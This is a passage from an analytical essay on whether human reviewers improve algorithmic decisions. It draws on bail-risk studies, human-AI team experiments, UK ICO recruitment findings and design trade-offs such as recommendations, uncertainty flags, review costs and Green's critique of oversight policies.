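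Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to compare the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk ones. The share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, an increase of about half. Part of this may have come from the predictions, because the new law also required judges to consider them, and Albright estimated that judges had been using them in only about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges were unlikely to have learned much from a "low risk" label in those cases.

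Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes some mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this account, but they would also fit if judges took the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted. The state had chosen a lenient policy. About 90 per cent of cases fell below its cut-off of 14 points, although judges had previously set lenient bail in only 32 per cent. A cut-off of 4 would have matched their existing practice.

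These estimates are good evidence that a recommendation can influence a decision even when a person makes it, which is what a test of material influence is meant to detect. They don't show whether the extra lenient decisions were right. They also suggest that a bank could change what its officers do by showing "decline" on the screen instead of "12 per cent", even if the model stayed the same.

Pressure on the reviewer can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Because the judges' agreement with the algorithm varied with the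 timing of elections, a high rate of agreement before an election did not show that they were using it well.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers test a tool's effect on both judges' decisions and the quality of those decisions. At a first hearing, a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return, called a signature bond, or requires cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores and some local policy choices into a recommendation.

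The researchers gave this material to the judge in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as, to its authors' knowledge, the first in the real world to test how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from their counts:

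| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge reached the same result as the tool in 70 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, a real but small effect. An auditor who saw only the cases in the right-hand column might conclude that the judge followed the tool three times out of four, because those cases don't show how often the judge would have agreed anyway. The recommendation had almost no effect on how many people had to pay, and mainly changed which people did.

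Seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's total number of errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted as errors both requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble and releasing someone who then caused trouble. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended release. They found no sign that the judge had become better at choosing when to overrule it.

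The tool alone would probably have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, compared with the judge's 25 per cent, and many of the extra people would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. The tool decided no cases in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its errors, and the comparison depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the unaided judge was clearly better if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better at ratios of 0.35 and above. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

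The published version also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and the model too classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. This is evidence about replacing the judge, but it doesn't show what would happen if the judge read the model's advice, because a judge might ignore its worst suggestions or find its written reasons too persuasive.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which showing the recommendation would help most. Their answer was to show it only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the tool also warned of violence, though even then the expected gain was small. The trial covers a single county, and the analysis uses interim data. A judge who sees the tool's output in half of all cases might also learn its patterns and apply them to the rest, which would make the tool's influence look smaller than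 it is. The researchers tried to limit this risk by using only each person's first arrest in the data.

### When judges overrule an algorithm

In a 2023 study of overrides, Angelova and colleagues measured what judges added to a tool, whereas the Wisconsin trial had measured what the tool added to the judge. They used 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges could depart from it for any reason.

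On any reasonable reading, the judges took a real part in these decisions. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. They also took the algorithm's advice into account. At the score where that advice switched from release to detention, the share of defendants they released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges improved on the algorithm's decisions by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Holding the release rate constant let them measure only how well each judge chose whom to release. Comparing at different release rates is a common mistake, because a judge who releases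 more people than the algorithm recommends will see more misconduct even if she is excellent at judging risk.

Some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released had been jailed before trial, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80 per cent see misconduct in 14 per cent of those released, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 15 per cent. If the pattern continues, a judge who released all of them would see it in 16 per cent, which is the estimate for everyone the algorithm would release. Without a method like this, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether the researchers assumed the worst or the best about every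 jailed defendant.

Using this method, Angelova and colleagues estimated that misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The researchers found that the other 10 per cent beat the algorithm in fairness as well as accuracy.

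The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. As with reviewers A and B, override rates alone could not have distinguished the two groups, this time in a real court. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), a hiring study cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers with high override rates ended up with worse employees overall. Both results count against Wagner's view that a good reviewer should regularly disagree with the system, at least as a test of quality.

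The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. They outperformed a second algorithm trained to imitate their decisions from the data on file, so they must have used something informative that wasn't in those data. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In practice, they also put too much weight on details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

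The weaker judges reacted to unrelated events too. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods of hearing that police had arrested a different defendant for a serious violent crime committed while on release. The better judges showed no such drop. The two groups didn't differ in demographics, political affiliation or years of experience, but the weaker judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

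A court can't simply use these results to pick out its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise, even though the average judge in the study had decided about 600 cases. A bank with seven reviewers would have the same difficulty. It might learn that review as a whole was helping without knowing which reviewers were responsible.

The judges' working conditions also limit how far the findings apply to human review in general. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes. More time, or a conversation with the defendant, might have given them better reasons to depart from the algorithm. The researchers also assumed that judges wanted only to prevent misconduct. The law gave judges no other aim, and the results were similar when missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes were analyzed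 separately.

The two bail studies compare different things, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In the city, the algorithm beat most judges in a comparison that removed any difference in threshold. In Wisconsin, the tool did worse than the judge, but its recommendation included a threshold that sent far more people to cash bail than the judge did, and the researchers counted the resulting errors against it. A tool can rank people well and still give bad advice if its threshold is too high or too low. That may be part of what happened in Wisconsin, though the tool may also have ranked people less well there.

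### Experiments that compare people, machines and pairs

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro and two co-authors, combined the results of 74 experiments on human-AI teams, with tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to do better than this benchmark when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was better. *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't*, a press summary from Neuroscience News, adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while teams did best at creative tasks such as producing text and images.

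A pair can fail that demanding benchmark and still do better than the person would have done alone, as did the officers who improved from 80 to 87 per cent. The benchmark is suitable for testing whether a reviewer adds accuracy to a good system, but not for an organisation that has to keep a person in charge and wants to know whether software would help that person.

Later work suggests that the experiments also put participants at a disadvantage. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. Participants typically attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases. Only 10 of the studies ever told participants the correct answers, so participants in the others had no direct way to learn when the AI was reliable.

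Berger and colleagues then re-estimated how far the pair's performance differed from that of the better partner alone. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the pair did worse:

| Studies | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback on outcomes | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explained its output, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
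| AI explained its output, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is the third, in which the AI explained itself, people never learned whether it had been right, and the pair did worse than the better partner alone. One plausible reason is that explanations make both right and wrong answers more convincing, and people can't tell them apart until they see some outcomes. The positive estimates are much less certain because their intervals include zero and they rest on few studies. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for some other reason.

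The studies without feedback more closely match most loan officers' situation, since even an accepted applicant may take years to repay or default. If the software also displays reasons for its score, an officer is in roughly the same position as the participants who did worst, although she has far more experience than someone who has judged 30 cases.

Experienced reviewers don't necessarily make better decisions when they see an algorithm's predictions. Angelova and colleagues report that Agarwal and co-authors (2023) gave professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions and found no average increase in correct decisions unless the radiologists also received contextual information. The predictions may well have changed some decisions. An average change of zero can mean that nobody changed anything, or that corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. A hospital would need to know which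 happened, because it would respond differently to predictions that everyone ignores than to predictions that help some patients and harm others.

### A fault that worked like a planted error

Employers can rarely plant serious errors in live cases, but software faults sometimes introduce them. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where call workers used an algorithm to help decide which reports to investigate. A glitch sometimes caused the tool to show them an incorrect risk estimate.

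The tool influenced the workers, whose decisions moved closer to its assessments once they had it. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues call decisions to reject a wrong score "corrective overrides". The workers must have noticed something in the reports that didn't fit the score, which is what an organisation hopes for when it has a person review a system's assessments.

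This is better evidence of useful review than a high override rate, because the workers departed from the tool more often when they had reason to. It doesn't show that children were safer, because the "right" score is only the one the algorithm would have displayed without the fault, and that score can also be mistaken. The glitch also tested only whether workers caught faulty scores. They may have been worse at spotting families whom a correctly working algorithm misjudged, since those cases may look ordinary in the file.

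Researchers could test a language model in the same way by inserting a few wrong conclusions into its summaries. They would need two versions of each mistake, one with only the answer and one with a fluent explanation, because a doctor or loan officer may catch the first and accept the second. They would also need unaltered summaries to check whether warning people that some summaries are wrong makes them reject good advice.

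### What UK employers said and what they did

Most organisations have none of this evidence and rely on their own descriptions of their practice, which are usually reassuring. In a UK government survey of organisations that use AI, cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 per cent said they checked the outputs, 67 per cent said they checked them significantly and only 2 per cent reported no oversight.

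The ICO compared such claims with practice in recruitment, gathering evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. Most of them believed otherwise and, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, described their tools as decision support because a hiring manager looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage.

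For candidates with low scores, however, the ICO found that managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers at all. In one of its case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everybody's answers. She has been trained to review all of the scores, but she starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager makes every click herself.

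The manager's care with the greens and the employer's policy of reviewing everyone are both real, but neither is evidence about the reds.

Managers can save a lot of time by skipping candidates with low scores. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts. Spending just one minute on each would take a manager 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Employers buy these tools to avoid that work, and the ICO found that the conflict between saving time and involving a person was most noticeable when employers rejected people. In a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

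Employers who believed they weren't making automated decisions hadn't put in place the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. Many had ordinary procedures for challenging a hiring decision, which the ICO calls a good basis to build on. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (31 March 2026), the ICO called on businesses to review how they use automated decisions in recruitment. They can add the safeguards or make sure a person is meaningfully involved in the decision on every candidate.

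The employers volunteered, the ICO did not conduct an audit, and it doesn't say how many employers it means by "most". Firms with something to hide had a reason to stay away, so the true picture may be worse, though over 30 employers can't represent the whole economy. The ICO also found that the label "decision support" was often wrong in recruitment, which weakens its inference elsewhere that true automation is rare because people remain involved. It based that inference on the many organisations that call their systems "decision support" rather than automated decision-making, which only 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using in 2024.

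The ICO also did not study what happened to candidates. Its evidence concerns whether a person affected the rejections, not whether the rejections were mistakes. If the candidates marked red were unsuitable, a careful manager would have rejected them too. They would still have been entitled to the safeguards, which depend on how an employer makes a decision and not on whether the decision is correct. The bail judges, by contrast, were clearly involved, and most of them made outcomes worse.

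An employer could test both points at modest cost. It could hide the colours for a random sample of candidates and ask the manager to choose from their answers alone. If she would interview 30 of every 1,000 red candidates without seeing the colour but only 2 when she sees it, the colour led her to reject the other 28. To learn whether those 28 were worth interviewing, the employer would have to interview them.

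## Designing the reviewer's role

If a colour on the screen leads a hiring manager to reject good candidates, the employer can hide it, but she then loses any useful information it contained. Most choices about a reviewer's role involve a trade-off like this. An organisation has to choose what the reviewer sees and when, which cases she gets, and what happens to her when she disagrees with the software.

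### A probability, a recommendation or only evidence

A recommendation is quick to read, and because it applies the organisation's threshold, every officer starts from the same policy. But an officer who departs from it may be penalised. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who chooses between a safe action, such as refusing a loan, and a risky one, such as granting it. She has information about the case that the algorithm lacks. She wants what her employer wants, except that she also suffers an extra loss, such as an audit or public criticism, if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

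The bank gains €100 on a repaid loan and loses €900 on a default, so its threshold is 10 per cent. If a default after the officer overruled "decline" would hurt her as much as losing another €1,000, her own threshold after a "decline" is 100/(100 + 900 + 1,000), or 5 per cent. If wrongly overruling "approve" would hurt her as much as losing another €100, her threshold after an "approve" is (100 + 100)/(100 + 900 + 100), or 18 per cent.

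| What the screen shows | Highest risk at which she lends | A mistake she makes |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 10% | None, if her estimate of the risk is right |
| "Decline" | 5% | She refuses someone at 7%, on whom the bank would gain €30 on average |
| "Approve" | 18% | She lends to someone at 15%, on whom the bank loses €50 on average |

In the second row, the officer has read the file and concluded that the applicant is a good risk. The bank has paid for her judgment but discouraged her from using it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the employer's losses never fall, and may rise, as the decision-maker has more to lose by disagreeing with the recommendation, and that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none.

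They also show that the best advice can differ from the decision the algorithm would make alone. In their main example, the officer and the algorithm each have a separate score between 0 and 1, and the loan goes bad if the two scores add up to 1 or more. With this bank's costs, an algorithm deciding alone would refuse nine applicants in ten. But advising "decline" that often would give the officer very little information, and the most useful advice is "decline" in half the cases. If officers are afraid to overrule "decline", the designer should generally have the algorithm advise it less often. These results are theoretical, though they fit Albright's finding that a recommendation by itself changed bail decisions.

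A probability only partly avoids the problem. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test. If a bank is known to refuse loans when the risk is above 10 per cent, a loan officer could easily read "12 per cent" as "decline".

The organisation can also show evidence without any conclusion. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, call "decision support" a misnomer for most medical AI, because the software gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgment. They imagine two patients whose measurements match at one moment, although one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A model that uses only that moment's data gives both the same prediction, but a chart of the past two days would show that one is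 recovering and the other is getting worse. The argument is good for illnesses like sepsis, where the change in a patient matters more than her current state, but Sokol and colleagues propose a research direction and don't test such a tool. Evidence also takes longer to read than a number, and somebody still has to choose which evidence to show.

Withholding the AI's probability also has a drawback, because seeing it can make people more accurate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. When people judged every statement, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent. Accuracy was about the same, at 72.5 per cent, when the AI's output was reduced to three levels, shown as probabilities of 24, 57 or 81 per cent. This suggests that people don't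 need a precise figure. It doesn't show that a red label is harmless, because people still saw a probability.

A bank that wants its officers to use what they know should usually show them a probability, and show "decline" only when no fact in the file could justify approval, such as when the applicant is 17.

### Her view before or after the output

If the officer records her view before she sees the score, the bank gets a judgment the score can't have influenced, and can later check how often the score changed her mind. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they accept an answer. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, but people find it less convenient or satisfying.

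Requiring the officer to form her own view before seeing the score also takes time, because she can't use the score to decide which files to skim. The bank therefore loses most of the saving it bought the software for.

A loan officer who writes down her own estimate before seeing the AI's can still count the same evidence twice when she combines the two. Suppose that 5 per cent of applicants default and that a run of missed payments triples the odds, which makes the right estimate about 14 per cent. The software's estimate already includes the missed payments. If the officer sees 14 per cent and triples the odds again because of them, she arrives at 32 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they know, although both rest on shared evidence.

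The bank could use a formula to combine the reviewer's estimate with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best statistical combination of their participants' estimates and the AI's would have been 75.3 per cent accurate. They got 74.9 per cent without collecting anyone's estimate, by letting the AI decide some statements and people decide others. The participants had already seen the AI's probability when they gave their estimates, so this doesn't directly test asking people for their estimates first. People may also exaggerate their view if they know that a formula will dilute it.

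Asking officers for their own judgment before showing them the score is therefore hard to justify in every case on accuracy alone. The bank could learn how much the score influences its officers by doing this in a random sample of cases, with much less work. Doing it every time makes more sense when the organisation may later have to prove that the reviewer thought for herself.

### Every case or only the uncertain ones

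The fact-checking experiment was mainly about how to divide cases between people and AI. Agarwal and colleagues first adjusted GPT-4o's probabilities so that they were calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the statements it rated at 80 per cent were true. Anyone who follows a calibrated 80 per cent will be right 80 per cent of the time. The designer then needs to know only how often people are right when they see each probability:

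| AI's probability that the statement is true | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if a person sees the probability and decides |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between about 33 and 69 per cent, and worse outside that range. A second group of participants tried several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
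|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The same, but people see its probability | 74.9% |

The last two arrangements beat the AI alone because people took over the cases it found hard. Showing them the AI's probability in those cases made almost no difference, because an estimate near 50 per cent contains little information.

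The best division of work between people and AI changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues predicted the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as before. The share of statements left to people would fall from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent, and the gain from involving them would fall from 2.3 to 0.4 percentage points. If people decided everything and saw the newer model's probability, they would be right 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 86.4 per cent for the model alone. Reviewers whose role was set in 2024 may therefore now add more errors than they correct.

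Loan decisions differ in important ways from this task, where the participants were amateurs, the statements were politically neutral, and both kinds of error counted equally. The approach also relies on the software's confidence being low when its answer is likely to be wrong. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't detect the limits of their abilities, and that an unusual case may not trigger a handover to a person. It suggests that a welfare system should alert staff when, for example, income records conflict with what a claimant declared. A bank's system could also alert staff to contradictory documents or income from two countries, whatever the model's confidence.

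### Hiding or flagging uncertain predictions

Once an organisation has found its uncertain cases, it can hide the prediction from the reviewer or show it with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first option selective abstention and the second selective friction. In the paper's version of friction, the reviewer always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag appears beside it when the model is unsure.

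They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50 per cent. The organisation picks a level above which it hides or flags the prediction. This works if 50 per cent is also the point at which the decision changes, as Sargeant and colleagues assume. It fails at a bank with a 10 per cent threshold:

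| Predicted chance of default | Entropy | How close is the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | Clear: lend |
| 10% | 0.47 | On the threshold |
| 12% | 0.53 | Close: refuse |
| 50% | 1.00 | Clear: refuse |

The bank should flag predictions near its own threshold and those where the model had few similar borrowers to learn from. If it instead flagged every prediction with an entropy above 0.9, it would flag applicants with a predicted risk between about 32 and 68 per cent, all of whom it would refuse anyway, and it would not flag the woman at 12 per cent.

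An algorithm can abstain from making a recommendation when it is unsure. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this frees the decision-maker to use what she knows without fear of overruling a recommendation, which can be worth more than the information she loses.

Sargeant and colleagues object that models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data, so abstention would send more applicants from those groups through a slower process, where the result depends more on which officer they get. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a lender would struggle to justify abstention when it could recalibrate the model for each group or use friction instead. They consider friction legally safer because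 everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer still has the prediction.

But friction can also do harm. When the model predicts that an applicant will repay but a yellow flag appears, a nervous officer may refuse a loan that the software alone would have granted. If flags appear more often for minority applicants, so will those refusals. Sargeant and colleagues call this the central risk of the design. As evidence that overrides often go wrong, they cite a study by Angelova and colleagues, which they describe as being about lenders, although it was about bail judges. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether flags cause different override rates for different groups, and they treat that question as a research priority. Until it is answered, a lender that uses flags should count its overrides by group.

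Both designs also leave a legal gap in the unflagged cases. If officers examine flagged cases closely but approve the rest with little scrutiny, the unflagged decisions may legally count as solely automated, even though an officer approved each one.

### What review costs

Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 decisions a year, and a reviewer who costs $40 an hour spends five minutes on each. Reviewers make 1,000 net corrections (errors fixed minus errors introduced), each worth $200. The least certain 20 per cent of cases account for 70 per cent of those corrections.

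| Cases reviewed | Cost | Net corrections | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | $333,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 | −$133,000 |
| Least certain 20,000 | $67,000 | 700 | $140,000 | +$73,000 |
| Other 80,000 | $267,000 | 300 | $60,000 | −$207,000 |

Each review costs $3.33, so reviewing pays for itself only if reviewers make at least one net correction in every 60 cases. They make one in every 29 uncertain cases, but only one in every 267 of the others.

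This result depends on the $200 figure, which leaves out the harm to the person if it covers only what the organisation loses from an error. Reviewing the other 80,000 cases would be worthwhile if each correction were worth about $890, which isn't excessive when someone has been wrongly refused a job or a home. Stopping short of full review may therefore be a mistake even if full review would cost the organisation more than it saves.

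If the organisation reviews only the uncertain cases, the other 80,000 decisions are solely automated under UK and EU law. Where those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must meet the legal conditions and safeguards for automated decisions, which also cost money. If 2 per cent of the people affected appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the appeals would cost $32,000. The arrangement would still have a net benefit of about $41,000, before counting any errors that the appeals corrected. Randomly checking 1 per cent of the automated cases would add less than $3,000 and would help the organisation find errors in cases the software rated as high-confidence.

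### Giving reasons with the output

The EDPS recommends that systems give both a confidence score and a clear rationale. A rationale should help a reviewer spot a bad prediction, but several experiments have found that explanations make people more willing to accept an output whether or not it is right. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations without feedback were associated with the worst results.

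The kind of reason the AI gives probably matters. "This applicant shows signs of financial instability" sounds convincing but gives the officer nothing to check. "Monthly income of €30, from the application form; no bank statements after March" gives her two facts to check, one of which is obviously a typing error. A list of the facts the model used also helps her avoid double counting, because she can see that it has already included the missed payments. Agarwal and colleagues note that a probability alone may not be enough when people and AI share information in this way, but that researchers have done little work on what form explanations should take.

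An organisation can also require reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI's recommendation. Sargeant and colleagues think this is probably the best protection against rubber-stamping, though they add that nobody knows which kinds of record improve decisions. A reviewer with 90 seconds per file will soon paste the same sentence into every one, so the requirement makes sense only with a smaller caseload.

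### Authority, workload, training and blame

A reviewer has less reason to work hard if she expects the software to make the decision. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask whether an employer who takes this into account should give the final decision to the human or the software.

In one model, an AI has some chance of finding the best option for the employer. The employee can also find a good option, and her chances rise with her effort, but the option she prefers differs slightly from the one the employer prefers. If only one of them finds an option, the employer uses it. Authority determines whose option is used when both find one.

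Suppose a bank wants to offer business customers the right loan. The best option is worth 100 to the bank, the officer's favourite is worth 90, and the AI's choice is worth half as much to the officer as her own. With a simple formula for the cost of her effort, the results are:

| The AI finds the best option | Who has the final say | The officer succeeds | Average value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
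| 60% of the time | Officer | 35% of the time | 70.5 |
| 60% of the time | AI | 20% of the time | 67.2 |
| 90% of the time | Officer | 27.5% of the time | 90.0 |
| 90% of the time | AI | 5% of the time | 90.5 |

With the weaker AI, the bank does better to let the officer decide. Her choices suit the bank less well, but she tries harder when she has the final say. The better AI should decide itself, even though the officer then nearly stops looking, because her effort matters much less.

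Athey and colleagues conclude from the same logic that if people's effort falls sharply as software improves, an employer may gain by using software that is deliberately less reliable, or even biased in a way the employee dislikes, to keep her alert. This may be right on the model's assumptions, but the model includes only the employer's and employee's gains. An applicant judged by deliberately worse software would have good reason to object. Planted errors that never reach a real applicant would keep reviewers alert without that harm.

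The drop in effort seems to vary in size. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's probability reduced their effort by about 10 per cent, which had little effect on accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which a more precise AI cut effort by nearly 40 per cent and people did better with a less precise one. An employer would have to measure the effect on its own staff.

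Reviewers' caseload depends on the design choices above. An organisation that sends its reviewers only uncertain cases should expect the average review to take longer than before, because it has removed the easy cases. If it keeps the old hourly target, reviewers will have to rush the hard ones.

Training should address the mistakes reviewers make. The fact-checkers trusted themselves too much, and 29 per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 percentage points to accuracy, while correcting any undue distrust of the AI would add 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite pattern in radiologists, who judged their own information well but gave the AI's too little weight. A single course on "working with AI" would therefore help only one of these groups. Trainers can find out which problem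 their staff have by asking them for probabilities on old cases and then telling them the outcomes.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, blame determines the size of the extra loss. A bank that investigates officers only when an override goes wrong creates the €1,000 penalty in the earlier example, and with it the officer's private threshold of 5 per cent. If the bank instead judges her by what she could have known at the time, her threshold should move back towards the bank's.

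### Green's case against relying on human oversight

These choices assume that a reviewer is worth having. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee such systems and concluded that most of this effort is misplaced. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security that makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms.

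Suppose a city wants to buy software that predicts which parents will neglect their children. Critics say the predictions are poor and that the software treats poverty as a sign of neglect. The city replies that a social worker will always make the final decision, and it buys the software. Nobody has fixed the software, and if it harms a family, the city and the vendor can blame the social worker.

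Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Parts of this already exist in British law. Public authorities have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. As Sargeant and colleagues explain, nobody had to prove that the software was biased, and the duty applies both when an authority buys a system and when it uses one. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

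Institutional reviewers also need the power to reject what they review. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Some reviewers do help, such as the hotline workers who resisted faulty risk scores. Green's proposal allows for this, since it would let an agency keep reviewers if it could show evidence that they help. Such cases are therefore a stronger objection to abolishing review everywhere than to his proposal.

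A committee that approves a system in advance can't account for facts that nobody foresaw. It may reasonably decide that missed payments should count against borrowers, but it won't know that one applicant missed hers because she was in hospital. Somebody has to be able to hear her explanation and act on it, so institutional oversight needs individual review alongside it, at least for people who ask.

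Other replies don't depend on accuracy. Even if a judge and a machine would send the same people to prison, many people would still want the judge. One reason is dignity. A person facing a grave decision should be able to explain herself to someone who can understand what prison would mean to her. Another is accountability, since a judge can give her own reasons and has to stand by them, and the public can criticise or remove her.

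These are serious reasons, and a study of error rates can't refute them. But they justify a hearing, which a nominal reviewer doesn't provide. An applicant gains no dignity from a stranger who clicks "confirm" after 12 seconds without reading her name. The argument from accountability also fails if the person who signs has no real power over the decision, because she then shields the people who do. Naming the manager who chose the software and its threshold may provide more accountability. Both arguments are also much weaker for small decisions. Few people would feel insulted if a machine refused them a higher overdraft limit, provided they could get a mistake corrected.

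### When open automation is better

An organisation that can't afford to review every decision properly can either pretend to do so or say that software makes the decisions and offer a proper appeal. For example, a bank's only reviewer may have 90 seconds for each of 300 refusals a day. She could instead spend the same 7.5 hours giving ten minutes each to 45 people who appeal. If no more than 15 per cent of refused applicants appeal, each of them gets a review long enough for her to find a mistake, and the bank pays no more than before. Those who don't appeal lose very little, because a 90-second review rarely helped them.

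Telling people that software refused them also lets them know what to challenge. An applicant who thinks an experienced officer has already studied her file may see no point in asking for another look.

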